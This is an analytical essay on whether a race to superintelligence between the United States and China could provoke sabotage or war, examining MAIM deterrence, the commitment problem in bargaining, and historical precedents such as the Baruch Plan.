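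The name MAIM recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), but MAD works through retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, and MAIM would make striking first a standing policy.

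The main trigger for a rival's response would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as the most likely route to a sudden, decisive lead, and also to a loss of control. The response would follow an escalation ladder, starting with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, the rival would move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the other side a chance to stop, and shows the attacker whether harsher ones are necessary.

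Hendrycks and Khoja list several rules to limit escalation. Governments should explain the escalation ladder in advance, tie each step to a specific threat to their security, and keep discussing which kinds of AI development they would not tolerate. They should add inspections and other verification so that nobody relies on spies alone. They should also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection itself as a drastic escalation.

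This last rule directly contradicts Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants American laboratories to lock down everything, while MAIM requires them to remain somewhat exposed. Delaney writes that a supporter of MAIM might build data centres in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in and needn't resort to missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if data centres became immune to covert sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The argument is sound, but it would be hard to persuade an American president to leave the country's most valuable technology within reach of Chinese hackers.

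### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Critics doubt that anyone could tell when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask where China would draw the line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier AI altogether, worries instead in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that by the time AI is doing its own research, there may be too little time left to notice and respond.

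Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. They point out that nobody knows precisely how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken the grid down. If verbal warnings fail, they argue, the first mild acts of sabotage will show that a state has gone too far. Their answer is fair about ambiguity in general, but recent events support the critics. By Aschenbrenner's account, AI has already begun to speed up its own development. No government has announced that this crossed a line, and it is hard to see why a slightly bigger speed-up would be different.

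Rivals may also be unable to see what the leading state is doing. Laboratories could hide projects underground or spread the work over many sites. Even an open project may reveal little to a foreign spy about what its models can do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something that it needs the inspections to detect. It could threaten other targets to force inspections, but that would be blackmail and much more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, since governments can deliberately increase both visibility and their capacity for sabotage, though the state in the lead has the least reason to do so.

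More fundamentally, sabotage may not be able to stop a project at all. Developers track a model's performance closely while they train it, so they would often notice interference and could go back to a saved copy. MIRI cites Stuxnet, which is usually considered a great success but probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on many data centres with different equipment and owners would be harder still. MIRI concludes that sabotage would delay a project without preventing it.

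The threat of delay does little to deter a government that thinks its survival depends on winning the race. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that giving up a programme leaves a government about as badly off as having it sabotaged. If sabotage would stop a project nine times out of ten, a government that carries on still has a one in ten chance of winning, which it would lose by giving up, so it should carry on if the only penalty is wrecked computers.

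Hendrycks and Khoja answer that carrying on has other drawbacks. To withstand repeated sabotage, a government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. Its rivals would also conclude from its refusal to stop or negotiate that it meant harm, which would justify harsher measures. They don't believe that a state expecting all this would keep racing regardless. They may be right, but then much of the deterrence comes from fear of those harsher measures, and MAIM is less of an alternative to threatening war than it first appears.

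Critics therefore worry most about escalation. Mazarr and his colleagues expect each side to study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity and to fear striking too late, a situation they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country that suspected an attack was coming might rush to finish its new AI, hoping it would protect the country. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case the threat of sabotage would fail when it mattered.

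Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states will spy on each other's laboratories and plan to disrupt them anyway, so it is better to have some rules. This is their best argument. It shows that MAIM didn't create the motive for sabotage, but frightened governments might still break the rules.

The rules fit Russia especially badly. China and the United States can each threaten the other's AI and offer to slow down their own. Russia can threaten their AI but has little of its own for them to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

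Delaney has tried to put numbers on the prediction. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The probability of the whole sequence is therefore about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China causes a delay that long and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome to fear. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that even a sympathetic analyst is far from treating MAIM as inevitable.

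### War games and models

In two war games described in MIRI's essay, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret. One was apparently Intelligence Rising, which usually has four teams representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The other was based on *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of how superintelligence might arrive. Both sides continued developing AI more slowly, and spying, cyberattacks and even missile strikes did not halt development in any session the essay's writer had seen.

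The sample was small, and the players' countries were not really at risk. The organizers also decide how well sabotage works in a game, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. The games are better evidence that people in this position try deniable methods first.

The mathematical model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also ends in sabotage. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off. The model then adds "wonder weapons" that upset the balance, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the outcome worse. That is a little surprising for repeated rounds, which often make cooperation easier because players can punish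 cheating later.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford argue against racing by taking the assumptions that people like Aschenbrenner use to justify it and asking what else would follow if they were true. They don't try to settle whether superintelligence would be decisive.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers. It also assumes that this advantage would come suddenly, since otherwise others could catch up or interfere before it became decisive. Governments must also understand this and care most about their own survival, or they would have no reason to race. But a Chinese or Russian government that understood this would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have good reason to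 attack the project. Katzke and Futerman add that Amodei's talk of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" gives such a government clear grounds for alarm.

They don't expect an all-out nuclear attack, which would be as dangerous to the attacker as American superintelligence. A rival might instead hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps a few tactical nuclear weapons. Having non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because leaders might think they could get away with it.

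Katzke and Futerman see three ways to race without much risk of war. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but the argument for racing assumes that it does. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rival might believe it could still win, which requires a close race. The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants would rule that out.

The argument works well against anyone who is certain both that superintelligence will be decisive and that rivals will accept defeat. It has less force against someone who only wants to stay ahead in case AI turns out to matter, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Even a rival government that recognises a threat to its existence might not attack, because it could decide that every available attack would make things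 worse.

They also dispute that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They call it a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather that nobody raced and will race only if it expects the other to. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 60 to a government, winning the race is worth 100, and a race that ends in war or a loss of control is worth nothing. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, racing alone is worth 80 on average, so the government will be tempted to cheat on any agreement. If the chance is 50 per cent, racing alone is worth only 50, and the government would rather hold back as long as the other side does too. People who disagree about how dangerous the race is will therefore disagree about whether an agreement could last, even if they agree about everything else.

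### Does an American victory guarantee a nuclear attack?

Some opponents of the race go much further and say that an American victory would almost certainly bring a Chinese nuclear attack. Their best argument swaps the two countries. If China were about to build superintelligence, refused to discuss it, and would soon be able to do as it liked with the United States, many in Washington would surely call for an ultimatum, and some would want to back it with nuclear weapons. These opponents argue that the Soviet Union could safely fall behind because the United States had no way to stop its missiles, but that if AI provided a way, the weaker side would have to act while its weapons still worked.

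Swapping the countries helps correct the habit of treating Chinese alarm as unreasonable. But saying that leaders would "have to" launch a nuclear attack leaves out several conditions. They would need to believe that the lead was real, that it would soon disarm them, that the United States would use it to ruin them, and that a nuclear attack would save them. They would also need to have given up on every milder option. A government that could still steal the model, bury its missiles or damage a few power stations would have little reason to start with a nuclear attack, the option most likely to destroy it.

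Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40 per cent chance that an American lead will destroy their regime, and a 90 per cent chance that a nuclear attack on the United States will. Waiting is then better than attacking. Now suppose that a campaign of cyberattacks would cut the danger from AI to 20 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of starting a ruinous war. Their overall risk would fall from 40 per cent to about 24, so sabotage looks attractive. These numbers are invented, but across a wide range of values, a threat to a regime's survival can justify a good deal of sabotage long before it justifies a nuclear attack. Sabotage could still go wrong and provoke retaliation, leading the two governments into a nuclear war that neither chose at the start.

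### Why a rival might wait

The strongest reason to wait is that a leader who strikes accepts an immediate risk of destruction to avoid a loss that may never come. The United States might not try to defeat China even if it could. Delaney distinguishes an advantage big enough to win from one big enough to win with almost no losses. With only the smaller advantage, Washington might still fear losing a few cities, or might prefer to trade and get rich.

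Chinese leaders may also not believe the forecasts. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see no approaching moment of profound disadvantage and think of AI as a gradual competition in which using it widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. China may also expect to catch up, as it has before, and a government that is months behind and good at copying has little reason to start a war over its position.

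In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examine what makes states attack to stop a shift in power and apply it to three AGI scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. If they are right, the country in the lead is the likelier attacker. Chinese planners would then have to worry about an American strike on their laboratories, particularly given Aschenbrenner's call for a Stuxnet to use against them.

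Their reassurance depends on what leaders believe. According to the study, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in his newsletter, Import AI, the risk of attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark warns that telling governments how powerful AI may become, as people who work on AI policy do, helps them prepare but may also make them more willing to fight over it. Aschenbrenner and Amodei have spent two years trying to convince Washington of almost exactly those four expectations, in public essays that Chinese leaders can also read.

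A spy's report or a startling demonstration might also end Beijing's disbelief within weeks, and its hope of catching up would fade if the gap kept widening. Fear of American retaliation would last longer, because it depends on submarines and missiles that already exist. Russia never had much hope of catching up in AI, so its restraint depends more on that fear and on its leaders' confidence that their own weapons will keep working.

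## Would a nuclear rival accept the deal it is offered?

A rival that decides against force must still decide whether to accept the deal. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect a good enough offer to persuade it. But much of what they would offer is promises about how the leading side will behave later, when it will be stronger and the rival will be less able to enforce them. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it.

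### Why a growing power's promises lose value

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why rational governments ever fight, when war is so destructive that some settlement should nearly always leave both sides better off. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, applies his argument to superintelligence. In its example, Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville in a war. If they divide what they are disputing roughly 80–20, each gets about what it could expect from a war without having to fight one.

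Now suppose that Strongland's chance of winning will rise to 99 per cent next year. It can promise to stick to the 80–20 split, but by then it will be able to demand nearly everything, and Weakville will have to give way. Weakville expects this, so it must choose between keeping 20 per cent for one more year, followed by almost nothing, and fighting now, with a one in five chance of winning.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how big the shift in power has to be. Let *p* be the chance that the leading state would win a war today, *D* the amount by which that chance is about to rise, and *d* the fraction of everything in dispute that a war would destroy. A rival that fights today can expect a share of (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If it waits, the leader will be able to demand (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*), which is what the leader could then expect from a war, and the rival will get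 whatever remains. A rival that cares enough about the long run does better by fighting today if

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Suppose an even contest is about to become 80–20 against the rival, so *D* is 0.3. If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, the rival gets 45 per cent of the original total on average by fighting now and 28 per cent by waiting. If war destroys four-tenths, it gets 30 per cent on average by fighting and 52 per cent by waiting.

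The formula is fairly reassuring about nuclear war. *D* can't be more than 1, so if a war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, no shift in power is big enough to make starting one worthwhile. A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy more than half. Sabotage destroys much less, so a smaller shift could justify it. But the formula fits sabotage less well, because sabotage rarely settles a dispute permanently.

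The speed of the shift also matters. If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, fighting is worthwhile only if *D* exceeds about 0.11. A single jump of 0.3 is well above that threshold, but if the same shift happens in ten steps of 0.03, with time to renegotiate after each, each step is below it. An AI lead that grows steadily is therefore easier to bargain over than one that arrives in a single intelligence explosion.

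Fearon points out that the declining state in this story fears the peace it will have to accept once its opponent is stronger, whether or not it also fears an attack. Even if Beijing were certain that the United States would never attack, it could still fear the terms Washington would one day set on Taiwan, trade or China's own politics.

Fear of a rival's growing power can lead to war even when neither side is greedy or misunderstands the other. Before 1914, Austria and Germany were afraid of Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would push harder anyway once it was stronger, so the promise wasn't worth making. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk a world war.

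The AI deal is also hard to accept because the rival would be giving up a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns could have lived without the islands, but they refused, largely because they thought Stalin would use his stronger position to demand more. The Soviet Union then invaded. China would face a similar risk if it closed its superintelligence project, because it would have much less to bargain with the next time Washington wanted something.

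In his 2025 essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI won't cause this kind of shift between nuclear powers. He accepts that it might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, but expects the threatened state to respond by strengthening its forces. He thinks a planned attack without warning is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. He concludes that governments have less reason than many suppose to take costly or extreme measures for fear that someone else will get AGI first.

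If he is right, much of the commitment problem disappears. The rival wouldn't have to trust the leader, because it could still punish the worst betrayals. But it would also need a deal less, so the leader would have to offer something better than a promise to leave it alone.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the choice facing a rival that does fear for its deterrent. Let the status quo be worth 100 to the rival, a deal that the leader keeps 60, and a deal that the leader breaks 0. The alternative to signing is sabotage. It has a 50 per cent chance of restoring the status quo, a 40 per cent chance of failing, which is worth 0, and a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, which is worth −100. On average, sabotage is worth

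0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = 40.

If *q* is the chance that the leader will break the deal, signing is worth 60 × (1 − *q*) to the rival, so it should sign only if it thinks *q* is one third or less. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of sabotage | Highest chance of betrayal the rival would accept |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | one third |
| Nuclear war is worth −400 | 10 | five sixths |
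| A kept deal is worth 80 | 40 | one half |
| A broken deal is worth 30 | 40 | two thirds |
| Sabotage works 20% of the time and fails 70% | 10 | five sixths |

A rival that is terrified of nuclear war will sign the deal even if it expects the leader to cheat. That fear helps the leader, but the leader can't do much to make nuclear war worse. It has more influence over the other factors, since it can offer better terms, make betrayal less disastrous for the rival, or protect its own data centres so that sabotage usually fails.

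A one in three chance of betrayal is a less generous allowance than it sounds, because the promise has to last. A risk of 2 per cent a year adds up to about a third over 20 years, during which the United States will hold five presidential elections.

The last row helps explain why a leader might prefer to make its offer late. As sabotage becomes less likely to work, the rival will accept worse terms from a less trustworthy leader. The leader also has less reason to offer decent terms and more to gain from breaking the deal, so the deal protects the rival less.

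The example leaves out important options, such as delaying the decision or signing and secretly continuing sabotage. It also scores a betrayal as 0 whenever it happens, though the rival would be better off betrayed after 15 good years than after 15 days. And it doesn't distinguish between a country and its government. A deal worth 60 to the Chinese people might be worth much less to the Chinese Communist Party, which would decide whether to sign.

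### Noninterference or democracy

The party would probably find Aschenbrenner's terms easier to accept than Amodei's. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner promises not to interfere in the affairs of countries that accept, so the party could go on ruling China. But Beijing regards Taiwan as one of its own affairs, and Aschenbrenner writes with alarm about China's aim of crushing "a free neighboring nation", so it is unclear whether the promise covers Taiwan. If it does, the deal abandons a democracy, but if it doesn't, Beijing may feel that it is getting much less than noninterference.

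Chinese leaders might also wonder how long the promise would last. Aschenbrenner's case for winning the race includes the camps in Xinjiang, the end of Hong Kong's freedoms and the tens of millions who died under Mao. These are good reasons to dislike the Chinese Communist Party, but a future American president could also use them to justify breaking the promise once there was little risk in doing so.

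Amodei's coalition, by contrast, would promote democracy and require its members to reject AI-powered repression. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also wants democracies' intelligence services to disrupt and weaken autocracies from within. A one-party state could perhaps join the coalition if it stopped using AI to watch and censor its people. But the party might well doubt that it could stay in power without this surveillance and censorship, and it would notice that the government offering the deal was also trying to undermine it.

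Suppose the party therefore values Amodei's deal at 30, even if the coalition keeps every promise. That is less than the 40 it expects from sabotage, so it will refuse however much it trusts the coalition. Inspections and guarantees wouldn't help, because they would make the party more certain of getting a deal it doesn't want. Amodei could improve the offer by saying that covert action would end when a country joined, and that the coalition would judge how governments use AI and leave the rest of their political systems alone.

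There is a strong moral case against going any further. Aschenbrenner himself warns that superintelligence could let a dictator police the population with obedient robots, detect disloyalty with near-perfect lie detectors and never again fear a coup. Earlier bargains with dictators left open the possibility that the dictatorship would fall, but a guarantee of noninterference and a share of superintelligence might help make one permanent. More than a billion people would have to live with the result without having been consulted, and Amodei can reasonably say that democracies have no right to sign away their chance of seeing the dictatorship fall.

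One reply is that a nuclear war would kill many of those same people, but I think a narrower promise is a better answer. The coalition would promise not to attack its rivals or secretly try to overthrow their governments, but it would keep criticising them and would not supply them with tools of repression. This would still be hard to negotiate, because the Chinese Communist Party tends to treat foreign broadcasts and foreign money for activists as interference, and it might say the same about an American chatbot willing to discuss the Tiananmen massacre.

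Russia would welcome a promise to leave its government alone, but it also claims a say over its neighbours, above all Ukraine. An AI deal would have to either address that claim or leave Russia and the coalition free to keep fighting over it.

### When to make the offer

The offer can work as its supporters hope only if the democracies' lead in AI is large enough for the rival to give up hope of catching up, visible enough for the rival's leaders to believe it is real, and not so frightening that they resort to their weapons. These conditions may never hold at the same time, because the evidence most likely to convince a government that it has lost is also the most likely to scare it.

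At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, short of the lead of about two years that Aschenbrenner wanted. Even in Anthropic's hopeful scenario, with tighter chip controls, the lead reaches 12 to 24 months only by 2028.

The gap in computing power is wider. In a 2024 footnote, Aschenbrenner estimated that Chinese chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He thought China could afford the difference, because manufacturing is a small part of Nvidia's price and chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. He left open how many chips China could make, which has turned out to be the harder problem. A country with fewer chips can still train a good model but can't run as many copies of it.

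American companies also find it hard to protect their lead. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to catch Chinese competitors who were extracting results from their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A lead of a few months, which rivals can partly close by copying, gives Beijing little reason to give up.

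Outsiders can only measure the models that companies release. The leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the American lead may be bigger than it appears. Washington could tell Beijing this, but Beijing would expect it to exaggerate. Fearon gives an example from July 1914, when Russia warned Germany that it wouldn't tolerate threats against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A claim is more convincing if a weaker or less determined state would be unable or unwilling to make it.

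Proving a military advantage can also weaken it. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were sure they could beat Japan and made no serious concessions. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than they realised, and its chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if the attack began at once. Japan might have obtained a settlement by showing the Russians why its chances were that good. But the Russians had no reason to believe announcements alone about the quality of Japan's army, and the Japanese plan might have stopped working if Japan had explained it. The United States would have the same problem with any AI capability that a rival could defend against once it knew the details.

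In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises a country leading the race not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. This is sensible advice for avoiding an attack, but it is hard to combine with a strategy that depends on the rival seeing that it has lost. A government could say that its lead is enormous economically but modest militarily. Given what Aschenbrenner and Amodei have already published, Chinese readers would probably believe the economic claim but not the military one.

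### The cryptography announcement

A recent announcement shows how a rival can learn that a capability exists without learning what it is. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) revealed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

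The American government had already described the danger in two different ways, so someone in Beijing trying to judge it could find official support for either view. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies said that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems that guard sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

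Chinese officials now know that American companies can break, or at least weaken, something people currently rely on, and that the US government knew this before they did. They don't know which of their own systems are affected or whether anyone has already read their messages. No public evidence connects the weaknesses with nuclear command networks, and random codes on paper would be safe in any case. But an officer responsible for such a network would have to check every link, and might trust the network less until the check was finished.

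The announcement also offers China some reassurance. The American government urged people to move to post-quantum cryptography, which China can do too. If the government had wanted only to exploit the weaknesses, it could have pressed for silence. The companies are moving their own systems by the first half of 2027. They also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", so Chinese researchers, who now know the weaknesses exist, may find them independently.

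Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers used AI to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so the researchers could explain the work in detail and let others check it. A lead is hard to demonstrate because the leader can safely prove capabilities that do little damage, but rivals mostly have to take the dangerous ones on trust.

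### Making the offer earlier

A rising state can reduce the commitment problem by making concessions before its lead is large. Fearon notes that such a state can have good reason to limit its new strength or give some away, because this weakens its rival's motive to attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. The modern equivalent might be for the United States to sell China more chips as American AI improves, which is the opposite of what Aschenbrenner and Amodei recommend.

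Starting early would also allow time to build trust. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments believe actions over words, especially when the actions fit what they already suspect. A government that had kept small promises for five years would be easier to believe than one that suddenly became generous after winning.

The objection is that a rival with a real chance of winning won't give up the race, and Aschenbrenner would add that either side could cheat. This is a good argument against seeking the whole bargain early, but a weaker one against smaller exchanges that each side can stop if the other cheats, such as limits on missile interceptors in return for limits on new warheads. Powell's formula also supports small steps, because neither side then has to give up so much power at once that a betrayal would be decisive.

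### Binding shares of the benefits

Several proposals would offer ownership instead of a vague promise of benefits. *An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, suggests a project run by the United States, its closest allies and the main countries in the chip supply chain. Other countries "in good standing" would receive equity and other benefits, while the rest would lose all AI-related trade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a single American AGI company in which people around the world and foreign governments' investment funds could buy shares. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, would share some power over the most capable systems as well as their benefits.

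Shares are better than a promise of generosity because they are specific and taking them away would alarm other foreign shareholders. But they depend on the courts and government of the country where the company is based. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Chinese officials would remember that when someone offered them stock in an American company.

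Under Forethought's plan, the United States would also have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone, since they would need only a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, so an outsider would want to know whether cutting off its benefits counted as major. Mueller suggests that a group of allies might reassure Beijing even without China in it, if Beijing thought the allies would restrain Washington. But they would have little chance to do so in ordinary decisions, because the United States could outvote them.

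Forethought also argues that if the first AGI project became so powerful that it was in effect a world government, countries outside it should receive major benefits and credible reassurance. That is the right aim, but such a powerful project would struggle to reassure them credibly.

A rival would be safer with assets that it physically controlled, such as data centres on its own territory and its own copies of the models. It would keep these if relations broke down, but they would also shrink the democracies' lead. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that countries which meet agreed safety and security standards could have access to advanced chips. Other governments might be able to switch the chips off remotely if a country broke the rules. This would help enforce an agreement, but it would also make the chips a much weaker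 guarantee against the governments that could switch them off.

### Verified limits on military use

A second kind of repair would limit what the leader could do with its AI and let the rival verify those limits. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the same volume why this is difficult. Civilian and military AI can be almost identical, so a state can easily pass one off as the other. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart might learn industrial secrets or find military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel whose rules would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware.

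Brundage is more hopeful about verification. He doubts that inspectors could tell from outside what a data centre was doing. But because a chip can perform only so many calculations a second, if a country accounted for how it had used most of its chips, others could estimate how much "dark compute" was left for secret projects. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work for MIRI, go further and propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to restrict AI training, with verification at its centre because neither country trusts the other.

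It may be easier to limit the equipment that a disarming strike would need than to limit the AI models themselves. An AI model that has learned to find submarines looks like any other file, but it needs sensors in the sea or in orbit, and a missile shield needs interceptors. A rival could count many of these things without reading anyone's software. But a better model might get much more out of existing sensors, so the limits would need regular revision.

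Such limits can also end. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. Fearon thinks the withdrawal helped prompt Russia's work on Poseidon, its nuclear torpedo. A treaty can still be valuable if the defences it limits take a long time to build. If building a dangerous number of interceptors takes three years, a rival that sees the first one being built has most of that time to respond.

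### Protecting the rival's ability to retaliate

The most direct fix is for the leader to promise not to threaten its rival's second-strike capability, and to arrange its forces so that the promise is credible. It could cap its missile interceptors, keep its attack submarines out of the waters where Russian and Chinese missile submarines patrol, and agree not to hack nuclear command systems. The last promise would be the hardest to verify, but a government caught breaking it would struggle to offer an innocent explanation.

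Letting the rival keep its deterrent would change the worked example more usefully than a friendlier speech would. If the deal were then broken, the rival might lose a great deal of money and influence, but not its existence. With a broken deal worth 30 instead of 0, the rival would accept up to a two in three chance of betrayal instead of one in three, because it could survive being wrong about the leader's intentions.

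China can do much to protect its ability to retaliate by building more mobile launchers and spare command networks, which doesn't require it to trust Washington. The United States could help by treating these measures as stabilising and not building more missiles and interceptors in response. That would be politically difficult, because a president would have to explain to Congress why a larger Chinese arsenal was tolerable.

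Mueller also warns that reassurance through vulnerability works only if the weaker side believes it could punish the stronger one severely enough to make it behave. Nuclear weapons meet this condition unusually well because a few warheads can do so much damage. A share in an AI company or a seat on a committee gives the weaker side far less power to punish.

If the United States left China's nuclear deterrent safe, it would lose most of its ability to threaten China into accepting the deal. China could refuse and carry on with its own AI programme, and the United States would have to offer better terms or accept that the competition would continue. Aschenbrenner would probably find this unacceptable, since he wants to stop other countries from building superintelligence at all. Amodei should find it easier to accept if his main aim is to keep democracies from being conquered.

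A deal that protects its nuclear deterrent would suit Russia best. Moscow might not value a minority stake in another country's AI programme. It mainly needs the AI leader to assure it that its missiles and submarines will still work in ten years, and the United States could do that without giving it any chips.

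## Do the historical precedents support bargaining from strength?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both cite historical examples to support their plans, and their critics cite others. None of these examples matches the situation the plans would create, in which a nuclear-armed state expects to lose its deterrent soon and must choose between a deal and an attack. Several are similar in some respects.

| Weaker side | Did it have nuclear weapons? | Did it expect to become defenceless soon? | What it did |
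|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No | No | Refused an offer and built a bomb |
| Japan, 1941 | No | Yes | Attacked |
| China, 1969 | A few | It feared a surprise attack | Agreed to talks and put its missiles on alert |
| Soviet Union, 1983–87 | Yes | Some officials worried about it | Planned countermeasures, then signed a treaty |
| Soviet Union, 1989–91 | Yes | No | Gave up its empire |
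| Iraq, 1990–91 | No | Apparently not | Refused an ultimatum and lost |

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, and it offered to give them up. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own the world's atomic industry, including uranium mines, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. An earlier American draft had relied on openness rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the whole system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005) neither side would compromise.

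Stalin had probably made up his mind before Baruch's speech, since he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb ten months earlier, two weeks after Hiroshima. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes his cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. The two men took care to look reasonable, and proposed permanent international inspection after a scientific adviser warned that they seemed to oppose all verification. Forty years later, Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for Moscow, was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

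The Americans had hoped that the bomb would make Stalin easier to deal with. The historian David Holloway finds in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that it made Stalin more cautious about war but less willing to compromise, because he feared that concessions would look weak and invite more pressure. Soviet diplomats took a tough line at the London conference of September 1945, weeks after Hiroshima. This episode is the closest precedent to a direct test of bargaining from technological superiority, and the American advantage seems to have made bargaining harder.

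Stalin could safely be stubborn because the American lead wasn't decisive. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that in 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and might make the population more determined to fight. That December's emergency war plan assumed that the allies would be too weak to hold Western Europe and would have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, so Western Europe was in effect Stalin's hostage. A nuclear-armed rival facing a modest AI lead would be at least as safe as Stalin was, and might well refuse the offer and catch up, as he did.

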